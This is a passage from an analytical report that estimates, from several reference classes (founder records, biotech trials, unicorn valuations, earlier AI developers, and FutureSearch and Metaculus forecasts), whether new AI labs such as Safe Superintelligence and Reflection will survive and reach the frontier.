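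A lab's suppliers may also keep it in business. Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, so part of that investment supports demand for Nvidia's own products. A supplier with this incentive might rescue a lab that a venture fund would abandon. But Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs that Leonis Capital counted, according to 新浪科技. If Nvidia cut back, many labs would lose a backer at once, and a reference class of past startups with unrelated investors would not reflect that risk.

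The calculation is much rougher for Safe Superintelligence, whose computing costs are secret. FutureSearch estimates that running ten times the company's present computing power will cost billions of dollars a year. The company's $8 billion would last four years at $2 billion a year and two years at $4 billion, or less if it has already spent some of the money.

### Founders who have succeeded before

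In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 American companies that joined a venture-capital database between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. They estimated the success rates of different founders, controlling for industry, year, location, stage of development and the investors' experience.

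| Founder's record | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Earlier venture-backed company succeeded | 30.3% |
| Earlier venture-backed company failed | 21.8% |
| No earlier venture-backed company | 20.9% |

Having founded a company before made almost no difference to a founder's chance of success unless that company had succeeded. Gompers and colleagues consider two explanations for the advantage of successful founders. These founders may be more skilled, or their record may make engineers, suppliers and customers more willing to work with them, which would help even founders who had only been lucky.

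Part of the skill seems to be timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders whose first success came in a good year for their industry did better with their next company than founders who had beaten their competitors in a bad year. The first group was also more likely to pick a good year and industry again.

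A forecaster who has raised the estimate for a neolab because its founder has succeeded before should add little or nothing for its famous investors, to avoid counting the same advantage twice. Companies whose founders had already succeeded had a 32.2 percent chance of success with an experienced venture firm behind them and a 31.6 percent chance with a less experienced one. For first-time founders, the chances were 20.9 percent with an experienced firm and 14.3 percent with a less experienced one.

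The success rates in this study are a poor guide to survival. A company that never goes public may carry on for decades or sell itself at a good price, and the boom of the late 1990s helped a quarter of the companies in the sample go public. The ratio between founders' success rates is more useful. Founders with an earlier success were about one and a half times as likely to succeed as first-time founders.

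#### Is scientific fame the same thing?

Neolab founders may not belong in the successful group. Ilya Sutskever probably does, since OpenAI, which he co-founded, has filed to go public, but it had not filed in 2024, when investors first backed Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean built their reputations inside large organizations. David Silver co-founded the video game studio Elixir, which closed in 2005. The rule that Gompers and colleagues used would put him among founders who had failed before, or among first-time founders if the studio had no venture capital.

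Fame could still help a lab attract money and staff, as a good record helps a founder, though it may not bring skill at running a company. The closest evidence comes from biotechnology, where the economists Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby found that firms had more products in development when their scientists co-wrote papers with star academics. But those stars were doing research with the firms, so the result may not reflect their fame, and promising firms may have found it easier to attract them.

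### Predicting success from a founder's profile

A newer dataset, *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), tests how well a founder's career alone predicts success. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile omits the founder's name and lists their education, jobs and earlier company sales or IPOs. A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million.

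In the dataset, 810 founders, or 9 percent, succeeded. Chen and colleagues estimate that the real rate is 1.9 percent, but they included extra successes to make tests more stable. They estimate that 3.2 percent of startups chosen by Y Combinator, a startup program, and 5.6 percent of those chosen by top venture firms succeed by this standard.

Nine language models were asked to pick out the successes. Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all successes that it picked. The F0.5 score combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

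| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4o had the best combined score, but its 29 percent precision depends on the extra successes in the sample. It picked 16.2 percent of the successful founders and, by implication, about 3.9 percent of the others. If it did the same in a population where only 1.9 percent succeed, its precision would be about 7.4 percent. That is above the top venture firms' 5.6 percent, but the firms choose only among founders willing to take their money, so the figures are hard to compare.

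Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, found that an earlier exit (a sale or listing) was the strongest signal in the public half of the dataset. Founders with no earlier exit succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, those with one 22.8 percent and those with two 60 percent. The 60 percent figure appears to come from only five founders. Ihlamur reports that 106 founders in the training data had at least one earlier exit and that 24.5 percent of them succeeded, which fits 23 successes among 101 founders with one exit and three among five with two.

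Prestigious degrees did not help identify successful founders. The unsuccessful founders whom Ihlamur's model wrongly picked had, on average, more prestigious degrees than the successful founders it picked. Eighty-four percent of successful founders had no earlier exit, which made them almost impossible to tell from the failures. The best system on the public leaderboard, which its developers trained for the task, scored 36.6 percent.

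Two features make the dataset nearly useless for assessing a neolab. It counts any company that has raised more than $500 million as a success, so all six labs qualified by the time they had raised their first billion. Chen and colleagues also removed founders whom models repeatedly recognized from their profiles, to stop the models from relying on memory. The most famous founders are the easiest to recognize, so the people most like Sutskever are probably missing.

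### The comparison with biotechnology

Biotechnology firms seem a natural reference class for neolabs because they spend years on research before they have anything to sell. Leonis Capital makes the comparison but thinks it breaks down over evidence, because a neolab has nothing like the series of trials a drug must pass. Each trial has set goals, and investors can revise the company's price after it.

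Investors can use a drug's progress through trials to estimate its chance of approval. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade group, measured how often about 9,700 drug programs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020. Multiplying the rates for the remaining stages gives the estimate.

| Stage the drug is entering | Chance of passing it | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
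| Phase I, mainly tests of safety | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase II, early tests of whether it works | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase III, large trials | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A drug that passes Phase II becomes about three and a half times as likely to reach the market, which can justify a much higher price for the company that owns it. By contrast, according to 新浪科技's translation of the Leonis report, Thinking Machines sought a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, about four times its previous $12 billion, in a round that did not close, although the public evidence about its research had changed little.

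Leonis overstates the contrast for labs that release models. FutureSearch reports that Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, entered a widely used index in 13th place out of roughly 100. An investor can learn something from that rank but cannot turn it into a probability of survival, because there is no large record of what happened to earlier labs with the same rank. Inkling's score also fell from 41 to about 25 when the index changed its method. Safe Superintelligence has no public score of any kind.

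The 7.9 percent approval rate applies to individual drugs, not companies. A firm with ten drugs entering Phase I would have about a 56 percent chance of getting at least one approved, if their fates were independent. It might also sell itself after a good Phase II result. Many neolabs are more like a firm with a single drug, though their researchers can change direction in a way that a chemist with a failed molecule cannot.

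The lack of clinical trials probably affects when neolabs fail as well as how often. A bad Phase II result gives biotechnology investors a reason to stop funding a company, and it arrives on a known date. Neolabs have no equivalent test, so they can continue for as long as their backers believe in them, and their failures may come later and cost more. If so, a forecaster who used closure rates from young biotechnology firms would expect too many early failures.

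Chipmakers also have high costs and long development times. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) covers 37,569 startups, of which 4.1 percent succeeded, 42.9 percent failed and the rest had no clear outcome. Among the 233 chip startups, 17.2 percent succeeded. But in each sample that the researchers used to test their system, 42 of the 48 successes were companies that had raised late-stage funding, while three had listed and three had been acquired. Chip companies may succeed more often by this measure partly because they need to raise more money. Like the VCBench rule, this measure would already count most neolabs as successes.

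### Why a billion-dollar valuation is a poor boundary

Unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, are a convenient reference class because the lists are public and include all six labs. But headline valuations are calculated as if every share were worth as much as the ones the latest investors bought, which usually come with better terms.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10 percent of a startup, which gives a headline valuation of $1 billion. In a sale, the investor can take either 10 percent of the proceeds or the first $100 million. If the startup is equally likely to sell for $1 billion or $100 million, the investor receives $100 million either way, so the price is fair. But the whole company is worth only $550 million, the average of the two sale prices.

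Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, used the terms in legal filings to estimate the fair value of 135 American unicorns. Headline valuations were on average 48 percent above these estimates, and 14 were more than 100 percent above. Recent investors had a guaranteed return if the company went public in 15 percent of the unicorns, a veto over a listing at a low price in 24 percent, and the right to be paid before all other investors in 30 percent. After adjusting for such terms, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

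The correction would not remove Safe Superintelligence from the class. If its last disclosed valuation, $32 billion, is too high by the average amount, the lab is still worth about $22 billion. But almost half of the companies a forecaster would compare it to may be in the class because their investors accepted a high price in return for strong guarantees, and companies that need such deals could easily be weaker than the rest.

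Unicorn failure rates also vary widely with the definition of failure. SaaStr, a publication for software founders, reports Carta's January 2025 findings on 616 companies that became unicorns in 2020 and 2021.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No new funding round | 374 | 60.7% |
| New round at the same or a higher price | 83 | 13.5% |
| Sale or stock market listing | 78 | 12.7% |
| New round at a lower price | 67 | 10.9% |
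| Shutdown | 14 | 2.3% |

Nearly 98 percent were still open or had been sold or gone public. But only 26 percent had been sold, gone public, or raised money without a cut in price. For an older group, Fortune (2021) reports research by Ali Tamaseb, a partner at the venture firm DCVC, who found that 16.9 percent of the unicorns founded between 2005 and 2018 had closed or fallen below a $1 billion valuation by 2021.

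PitchBook records a fall in a company's valuation only when the company raises money at a lower price. Granda and colleagues count 245 companies that have dropped below $1 billion since 2016, with a median fall of 67 percent from their peak. But nearly half of the 1,743 current unicorns have not raised money for more than two years, so nobody has tested their valuations in that time. A lab with enough cash to avoid raising money could keep its old valuation in the database long after its research had failed.

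### How far apart the classes are

| Class | Share that survived or succeeded | Sample | Main mismatch with a neolab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer AI companies at seed stage | 84% had not failed, or 65% if weighted by money raised | Part of a sector with about 6,800 deals since 2015 | The average successful round was about $4 million |
| Consumer AI companies at Series D or later | 99% had not failed | Part of the same sector | Most have customers |
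| All startups in *From Ideas to Actions* | 57% had not failed | 37,569 companies | Most are small, and over half have no clear outcome |
| Chip startups | 17% succeeded | 233 companies | Late-stage funding counts as success |
| Founders with an earlier success | 30% went public or filed to | A few hundred of 8,753 founders | Most neolab founders are known for research |
| Founders in VCBench | 9% succeeded, or 1.9% in reality | 9,000 founders | Raising $500 million counts as success |
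| Drugs entering Phase I | 7.9% gained approval | About 9,700 programs | Drugs are not companies, and trials supply staged evidence |
| Unicorns of 2020 and 2021 | 98% had not shut down | 616 companies | Many had products and revenue |
| Unicorns founded from 2005 to 2018 | 83% had neither closed nor fallen below $1 billion | About 200 companies | Many had products and revenue |

The figures run from 1.9 to 99 percent, but much of that gap exists because some classes measure large successes and others measure survival. Among the classes that measure survival, the range is still 57 to 99 percent. For the six labs, a 57 percent survival rate implies two or three failures, while a 99 percent rate implies a 94 percent chance that all six survive, if their fates are independent. None of these classes covers the situation Reflection may face in 2028, when it could have hundreds of employees and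 no large source of revenue, and would have to persuade investors to pay for several more years of computing.

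## Estimating whether a new lab will reach the frontier

A lab can stay in business for years without building one of the world's best models. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, has done so since 2019. Forecasting whether a lab will reach the frontier requires a much smaller reference class than the startup databases, one limited to companies founded to train general-purpose AI models.

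### Fifteen companies that tried

The table lists fifteen such companies, founded between 2015 and 2023. It excludes the neolabs, which are the cases to forecast, and established companies such as Google and Meta. The funding totals are rounded figures from public announcements.

| Company | Founded | Raised | Frontier entry | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | over $150 billion | 2020 (GPT-3) | In the top ten |
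| Anthropic | 2021 | over $50 billion before its listing | March 2023 (Claude) | In the top ten |
| xAI | 2023 | about $40 billion | July 2025 (Grok 4) | Part of SpaceX, outside the top ten |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | financed at first by the hedge fund High-Flyer | January 2025 (R1) | Outside the top ten |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | over $2 billion | July 2026 (Kimi K3) | Outside the top ten |
| Mistral | 2023 | over $3 billion | Arguable (February 2024) | Outside the top ten |
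| Inflection | 2022 | $1.5 billion | Arguable (November 2023) | Lost its leaders to Microsoft in 2024 |
| Cohere | 2019 | over $1.5 billion | No | Sells to businesses |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | over $1 billion | No | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | 2021 | over $1 billion | No | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Baichuan | 2023 | about $1 billion | No | Turned to medical AI |
| 01.AI | 2023 | several hundred million dollars | No | Stopped training its largest models |
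| Adept | 2022 | about $400 million | No | Lost its leaders to Amazon in 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | about $200 million | No | Lost its founders to Google in 2024 |
| Stability AI | 2019 | over $200 million | No | Makes image and media models |

FutureSearch dates frontier entry with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is too recent to cover the oldest labs, so the dates for those labs are judgments. Mistral and Inflection are the hardest to classify. Each announced a model as second only to OpenAI's GPT-4, based on benchmark results it had published itself. Seven of the fifteen companies (47 percent) reached the frontier if both count, and five (33 percent) if neither does.

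The evidence for Moonshot is mixed. On August 5, 2026, FutureSearch (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 had entered the index in third place in July, and named Moonshot among the companies in the top five. The background to its forecasting question, published a day later, lists only Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five. Both could be right, because rankings change often and a single appearance is enough to count.

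Few of these companies stayed at the frontier. In November, only two of the fifteen, OpenAI and Anthropic, still had a model in the top ten, and Google's models filled the other places, according to FutureSearch's *Will any Thinking Machines Lab model rank in the top 10*. Tenth place required a score of 55.3. Moonshot's best model scored 46.5 and xAI's 35.5, although both companies had been near the top in July.

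### What the denominator does to the success rate

The same few successes give very different rates, depending on which labs a forecaster divides by.

| Labs counted | Number | Reached the frontier | In the top ten in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that have released a leading model | 5 | 5 (100%) | 2 (40%) |
| Developers that raised about $1 billion or more | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
| All fifteen developers | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
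| The ten billion-dollar developers and the six neolabs | 16 | 4 (25%) | 2 (13%) |
| Leonis Capital's neolabs | 119 | None known (0%) | None (0%) |

The success rate in that class is 100 percent by definition, since a lab gets into it by succeeding. People still reason this way when they argue that Safe Superintelligence could reach the frontier in two years because Anthropic did. Anthropic's example shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

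The 40 percent rate for billion-dollar developers has a subtler fault, which is that investors give more money to labs that already have good models, so a large total is partly a result of success. Anthropic raised most of its money after it released Claude, whereas a neolab has its billion dollars before it has a leading model. A fairer class would include only developers that raised a billion dollars before reaching the frontier or without ever reaching it. OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot clearly qualify as successes. Anthropic was near the billion-dollar threshold in March 2023, and without it the rate is three in nine, or 33 percent.

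DeepSeek is missing from the billion-dollar class because a hedge fund paid for its early work. A funding threshold therefore excludes the fastest of the five successes, which reached the frontier in about 18 months.

Someone compiled the list of fifteen companies from memory, and people remember successes better than failures. Adding three smaller developers that also belong on it, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Reka, lowers the rate from 33 to 28 percent. If another dozen labs tried and closed with little notice, the rate would fall to 17 percent. Even with a perfect list, the standard error for a rate of 33 percent among fifteen companies is about 12 points.

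The zero for Leonis's 119 neolabs is the least useful figure in the table because many of those companies are not trying to build a leading general model, and most of those that are have had less than three years to do it.

### Most neolabs are too young to have failed

The ages at which the five successful developers reached the frontier show how much difference youth makes.

| Time since founding | Companies that had reached the frontier | Share of the fifteen |
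|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 0% |
| 2 years | DeepSeek | 7% |
| 2½ years | DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI | 20% |
| 3½ years | The same three and Moonshot | 27% |
| 5 years | The same four and OpenAI | 33% |

In December 2026, Safe Superintelligence is two and a half years old, Reflection AI a little older, and Thinking Machines not yet two. The other three labs have existed for about a year or less. Suppose that each was exactly as likely to succeed as the fifteen. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection would each have had a 20 percent chance of reaching the frontier by now, Thinking Machines a 7 percent chance, and the others almost none. The chance that none of them would have done it yet is

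0.80 × 0.80 × 0.93 = 0.60

So a forecaster should expect none of the six labs to have succeeded by now, even if they are as good as their predecessors. If none had succeeded by December 2029, the same calculation would put the chance of this at about 13 percent, which would start to be evidence that they are weaker than their predecessors.

The older companies have censored outcomes too. Mistral, Baichuan and 01.AI are all under four years old, and Mistral could still produce a leading model, so the class may end up with more than five successes.

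A forecaster should count a deal that ends a lab's own research as a failure, because the lab is no longer trying to reach the frontier. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has discussed buying Reflection outright or hiring its staff and taking its technology. The talks were at an early stage in October. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all lost their leaders within three years of their founding, and none has produced a leading model since.

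### The frontier has moved

Forecasting from the 2015 to 2023 success rate also assumes that reaching the frontier has not become harder. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars. FutureSearch (2026) told its forecasters that a frontier model now requires a training run that costs billions of dollars and uses hundreds of megawatts of power.

The index makes entry even harder because it lists a model separately for each level of reasoning effort. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held three of the top five places. A lab could therefore have the third-best model and still miss the top five. Nobody counted that way when GPT-3 and the first Claude came out, so the older labs in the class faced an easier test.

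The best models are also improving faster. On Epoch AI's separate index, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, and its o3 scored 147.1 seven months later. A new lab that took those seven months to match o1-mini would have been about 10 points behind when it released its model.

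The neolabs have much more money than most of their predecessors. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, Safe Superintelligence was just over two years old and had raised about $8 billion, more than any of the fifteen at that age except xAI. But the leaders' spending has grown too. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines, the best-equipped of the six, to have about 0.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading toward 10 gigawatts. The median forecast for AMI Labs is 0.028 gigawatts.

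These changes push the base rate in opposite directions, and fifteen companies are too few to tell which has the larger effect. The most recent successes suggest that the harder test has slowed new labs but not stopped them. DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot all began in 2023 and took about 18, 28 and 40 months, respectively, to reach the frontier.

### The models released so far

Only two of the six labs have released general models, and all of them rank far below the leaders.

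| Model | Lab | Released | Index score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 15, 2026 | 41, later about 25 on a revised scale | 29 points below fifth place in October |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | October 16, 2026 | 30 | 24 points below fifth place |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | November 5, 2026 | 31 | about 25 points below tenth place |

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a large improvement over Inkling. But when Inkling scored 25, FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* put tenth place on the index at about 52, and that gap of about 27 points has hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the index has since moved to a new version.

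More computing power may not close the gap to the frontier. The original Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each word or fragment it processes. The smaller Inkling-Small uses 12 billion and scored slightly higher. FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 5 percent chance of a top-ten model before 2028, partly because its big Nvidia installation only starts arriving in early 2027 and four of the lab's six original co-founders have left.

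Reflection trails both closed models and other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. FutureSearch ranks Reflection's Beam tenth among open-weight models, 16 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It estimates an 11 percent chance that a Reflection model will lead that category at some point before 2028. Even this low estimate is partly due to how often the leader changes, since leading briefly would count.

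Neither lab is aiming only at the index. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines has acknowledged Inkling is not the strongest model available and is betting that businesses want a model they can adapt. Reflection has promoted Beam's low cost per finished task. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) explains that the lab trained Beam to complete tasks with fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. By the companies' own figures, Beam still does worse than the top Chinese models on a common test of command-line tasks.

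A low score is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a lab that was only trying to top the ranking. But it is good evidence about when a lab reaches the frontier, whatever the lab's goals.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch has forecast when each of the six labs will first have a frontier model. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch sees a 10 percent chance that a lab's date falls before its range and a 10 percent chance that it falls after the range or never comes.

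| Lab | Median date | Range | Age of the lab at the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 6.8 years |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 7.6 years |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 6.9 years |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | about 11 years |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 11.4 years |
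| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | about 13.5 years |

Every median forecast is later than the slowest success among the fifteen developers, OpenAI, which took about four and a half years. Over the next few years, though, the forecasts are close to the historical record. A third of the older companies reached the frontier within five years, and FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence a 10 to 50 percent chance of doing so by June 2029, five years after its founding.

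The forecasts for later dates are surprisingly optimistic. FutureSearch's range gives Safe Superintelligence a 90 percent chance of a frontier model by July 2039. That leaves only a 10 percent chance that the lab will not have one by then for any reason, including failed research, running out of money, or being absorbed by a larger company. Three of the fifteen older companies lost their leaders to larger companies in 2024 alone. The medians and ranges imply that, on average, more than three of the six labs will have reached the frontier by mid-2039, whereas two companies held the whole top five when FutureSearch set the question.

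This is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's commentary, which calls the labs' chances of competing obviously low. The way FutureSearch asked the question may partly explain the mismatch. Forecasters had to give a date, and FutureSearch told them to express an acquisition, a closure or a very unlikely outcome through late percentiles. A forecaster who thinks a lab has a 40 percent chance of never succeeding should give "never" for every percentile above the 60th. Asking first for a probability of success, and then for a date if the lab succeeds, would have made the chance of never succeeding harder to overlook.

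#### How FutureSearch produced them

FutureSearch asked one question about each lab and published a written rationale with each answer. An unreleased model counts only if credible reports and at least one independent expert establish that it is comparable to the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Safe Superintelligence would almost certainly have to qualify as a frontier lab with an unreleased model. FutureSearch estimates a 42 percent chance that the lab will have published nothing by the end of 2028. For a lab this secretive, the forecast date depends on both when it trains the model and when outsiders find out, which could be years later.

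The rationales mostly take the inside view, going through each lab's money, computing, staff and strategy. FutureSearch then adjusted the estimates for what it calls the structural hurdles that all challengers face in catching up with richer companies. This pushed Safe Superintelligence's estimate back by a few months, Discovery Loop's back by several years, and the far end of Reflection's range to "never". The adjustment works like an outside view because it applies what is true of challengers in general to each lab. But FutureSearch doesn't list the challengers behind it or give a success rate, so others can't check its size.

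The Discovery Loop rationale is the only one of the six with a section on base rates. It compares the company with xAI, which took about 28 months to reach the frontier; Moonshot, which took about three years; and Safe Superintelligence, which had released nothing after two. FutureSearch concluded that Discovery Loop would need at least three years or so, even if it changed course at once and raised billions. The comparison omits Adept, Inflection, Cohere and the other companies that tried and fell short. With two successes and one lab whose outcome is unknown, it can suggest how long success takes but not how often labs succeed. Burnham's list of companies that reached $100 billion in sales has the same gap.

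For Safe Superintelligence, FutureSearch used Inkling as the closest comparison because it came from a well-funded new lab and scored about 20 points below the best models. Using neolabs to forecast each other is reasonable when so few older cases exist, but it means the six forecasts are not independent. Inkling's weak result lowers the estimate for Safe Superintelligence, and that company's silence lowers the estimate for Discovery Loop.

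The medians have also moved quickly. FutureSearch's median date for Safe Superintelligence to have a frontier model moved from early 2029 in August to April 2031 in October. The main public news in between was that a rumored August release did not happen. Ineffable's median moved from June 2035, in FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, to October 2036, although the lab had still published nothing. Shifts of one or two years on so little evidence suggest it is better not to read much into the exact dates, or into the six-month gap between Safe Superintelligence and Reflection.

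FutureSearch checks its forecasts, and one has already resolved. In August it gave a median release date of January 2027 for Reflection's flagship model, with a range starting in mid-October 2026. Reflection released the model, Beam 1.0, on October 16, at the start of that range.

### The Metaculus question

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have been answering a related question since May 2024. The question, *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), counts labs that lead within two years of their founding.

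| Number of new leading labs | May 2024 or soon after (14 forecasters) | November 2025 (33 forecasters) | June 2026 (41 forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 43.8% | 40.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.9% | 44.9% | 32.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| 6 or more | 6.8% | about 3% | about 5% |

The June figures come from Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, a page that also shows related questions. Forecasters became somewhat less confident in new labs between November and June. Reflection's two-year deadline passed during that period, and Safe Superintelligence's arrived in June.

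Among the fifteen developers, only DeepSeek reached the top five within two years. If "leading" meant the top five, a forecaster using this class would expect about one success for every fifteen labs that tried. Of the six neolabs, only Discovery Loop has a two-year window that runs well into 2028.

"Frontier" can also have a much looser meaning. One definition written for forecasting questions counts any lab that has, in the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. Inflection and xAI would probably both have met that definition within two years of their founding, and Safe Superintelligence might meet it with a model that nobody would rank near the top. Several neolabs could therefore qualify without any of them reaching the frontier in the stricter sense. A forecaster should not use the Metaculus forecast in place of FutureSearch's, even as a rough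 check, without first confirming which meaning applies.

The companion question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) raises the same difficulty. By November 2025, its 67 forecasters had settled on six. A year later, only three companies were in the index's top ten. Much of that difference may come from where each question sets its cutoff.

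### Is investing in a neolab a bet against fast progress?

FutureSearch infers that neolabs pay off only if AI progress slows down, and that their investors must therefore expect large language models to plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, and even Google, Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up. Both leaders are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, each model will help them build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, and labs that start years behind will fall further back. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI in about 2031, and expects most neolabs to reach the frontier then or later.

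The timing supports the argument that superhuman AI will make new labs irrelevant better for some labs than for others. The median dates for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs are five to eight years after 2031. Safe Superintelligence's median is April 2031, about when superhuman AI is expected to arrive, so by FutureSearch's figures the two are about equally likely to come first.

Investment in a new lab is weaker evidence that investors expect slow progress. They may be betting on an outcome they think unlikely, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Suppose Safe Superintelligence would be worth $200 billion if progress were slow enough for it to catch up, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring dilution from later funding rounds, someone who invested at a valuation of $32 billion would break even on average if the chance of slow progress were 16 percent. An investor could make that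 bet while thinking fast progress five times as likely as slow.

Investors can also profit without the lab ever reaching the frontier. A larger company might buy Reflection for its researchers within a year or two, long before anyone knows whether it would have built a leading model. An investor who expected superintelligence in 2031 could still find a 2028 sale attractive. Radical Ventures similarly attributes Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation to the lab's team and its goals, since the lab had demonstrated nothing.

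#### A different technical route

The labs themselves answer that they are taking a different approach from the leaders. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the lab they invested in as building a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training on human data. They hope it will lead to superintelligence. Anyone who invests for this reason is betting that very powerful AI will come from a method the leaders are neglecting. FutureSearch doesn't allow for this in its argument, because it equates fast progress with progress by the leaders.

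AMI Labs fits the argument better. It is building world models, which learn from video and physical interaction, instead of large language models. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that LeCun has suggested the company might not have a product for about five years. Someone who expected language models to transform the economy before then would have little reason to wait for one.

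A different route helps a new lab less if the leaders can copy it. If Ineffable showed that its method worked, OpenAI and Google could try it with far more computing. A new lab would then need either a secret that was hard to reproduce or a lead long enough to matter. Safe Superintelligence's extreme secrecy makes sense as an attempt to keep such a lead, but it also leaves outsiders with no evidence that the lab has one. The record of the fifteen developers doesn't help here, because all five successes used large language models.

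The defence also doesn't cover every neolab. Thinking Machines and Reflection both train large language models by broadly the same methods as the leaders. They differ commercially by letting customers adapt the models or run them on their own computers. That could make either company a good business, and FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines is the most likely of the six to become one without ever having a frontier model. But these commercial differences are no reason to expect a frontier model sooner.

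#### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop doesn't fit the argument at all, as FutureSearch admits. According to Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*, the company wants AI to propose experiments, run them, learn from the results and repeat, starting with machine-learning research. That is very close to the recursive self-improvement its investors are supposed to be betting against. FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First* quotes a lead investor who described the goal as "recursively self-improving superintelligence".

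Discovery Loop may also be a different kind of company. If it builds mainly on other companies' models, as FutureSearch expects, faster progress at the frontier would improve its product. The danger is that OpenAI or Anthropic automates research just as well and doesn't need its service. According to FutureSearch, Discovery Loop had no product, named customer or published research as of mid-November, so it offers no evidence on the question yet.

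For a company like this, FutureSearch suggests another reference class, Google DeepMind's record of applying AI to science. DeepMind succeeded quickly where a computer could check the result or good data already existed. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had more than 100,000 known structures to learn from and a regular blind contest to test it. Projects that depended on laboratories or institutions went more slowly. Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021 to develop drugs using AlphaFold, reached its first clinical trial only in 2026.

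From this record, FutureSearch estimates a 21 percent chance of a recognized breakthrough by the end of 2028 if Discovery Loop focuses on chip design, and 7 percent if it focuses on medicines. This reference class has problems too, because it contains only the projects of one organization, which Google financed, and because anyone explaining why some projects went quickly already knows which ones did. FutureSearch adds that the estimates make every field look better than it is, since Discovery Loop would choose a field only after promising early experiments in it.

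If Discovery Loop and AMI Labs don't belong in the class, the frontier rate rises slightly. With all six neolabs included, four of sixteen billion-dollar labs have reached the frontier, or 25 percent. Without those two, the rate is four of fourteen, or 29 percent. The gap would widen if more of the other labs reached the frontier.

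## Weighting several classes

The share of AI developers that reached the frontier ranged from 17 to 47 percent, depending on which companies the class contained and what counted as success. Cheng's model selection would pick one class and drop the rest. A forecaster can also keep several classes and weight them, either company by company or by combining the rates of whole classes.

### Weighting cases by similarity

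*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) contains two tests of weighting. Lovallo and Kahneman had earlier written the paper that contrasted the inside and outside views.

In one test, private-equity investors described a deal they were working on, set out its key steps and milestones, and forecast its rate of return. They then recalled two similar past deals, compared their quality with the current deal's, and wrote down the past deals' returns.

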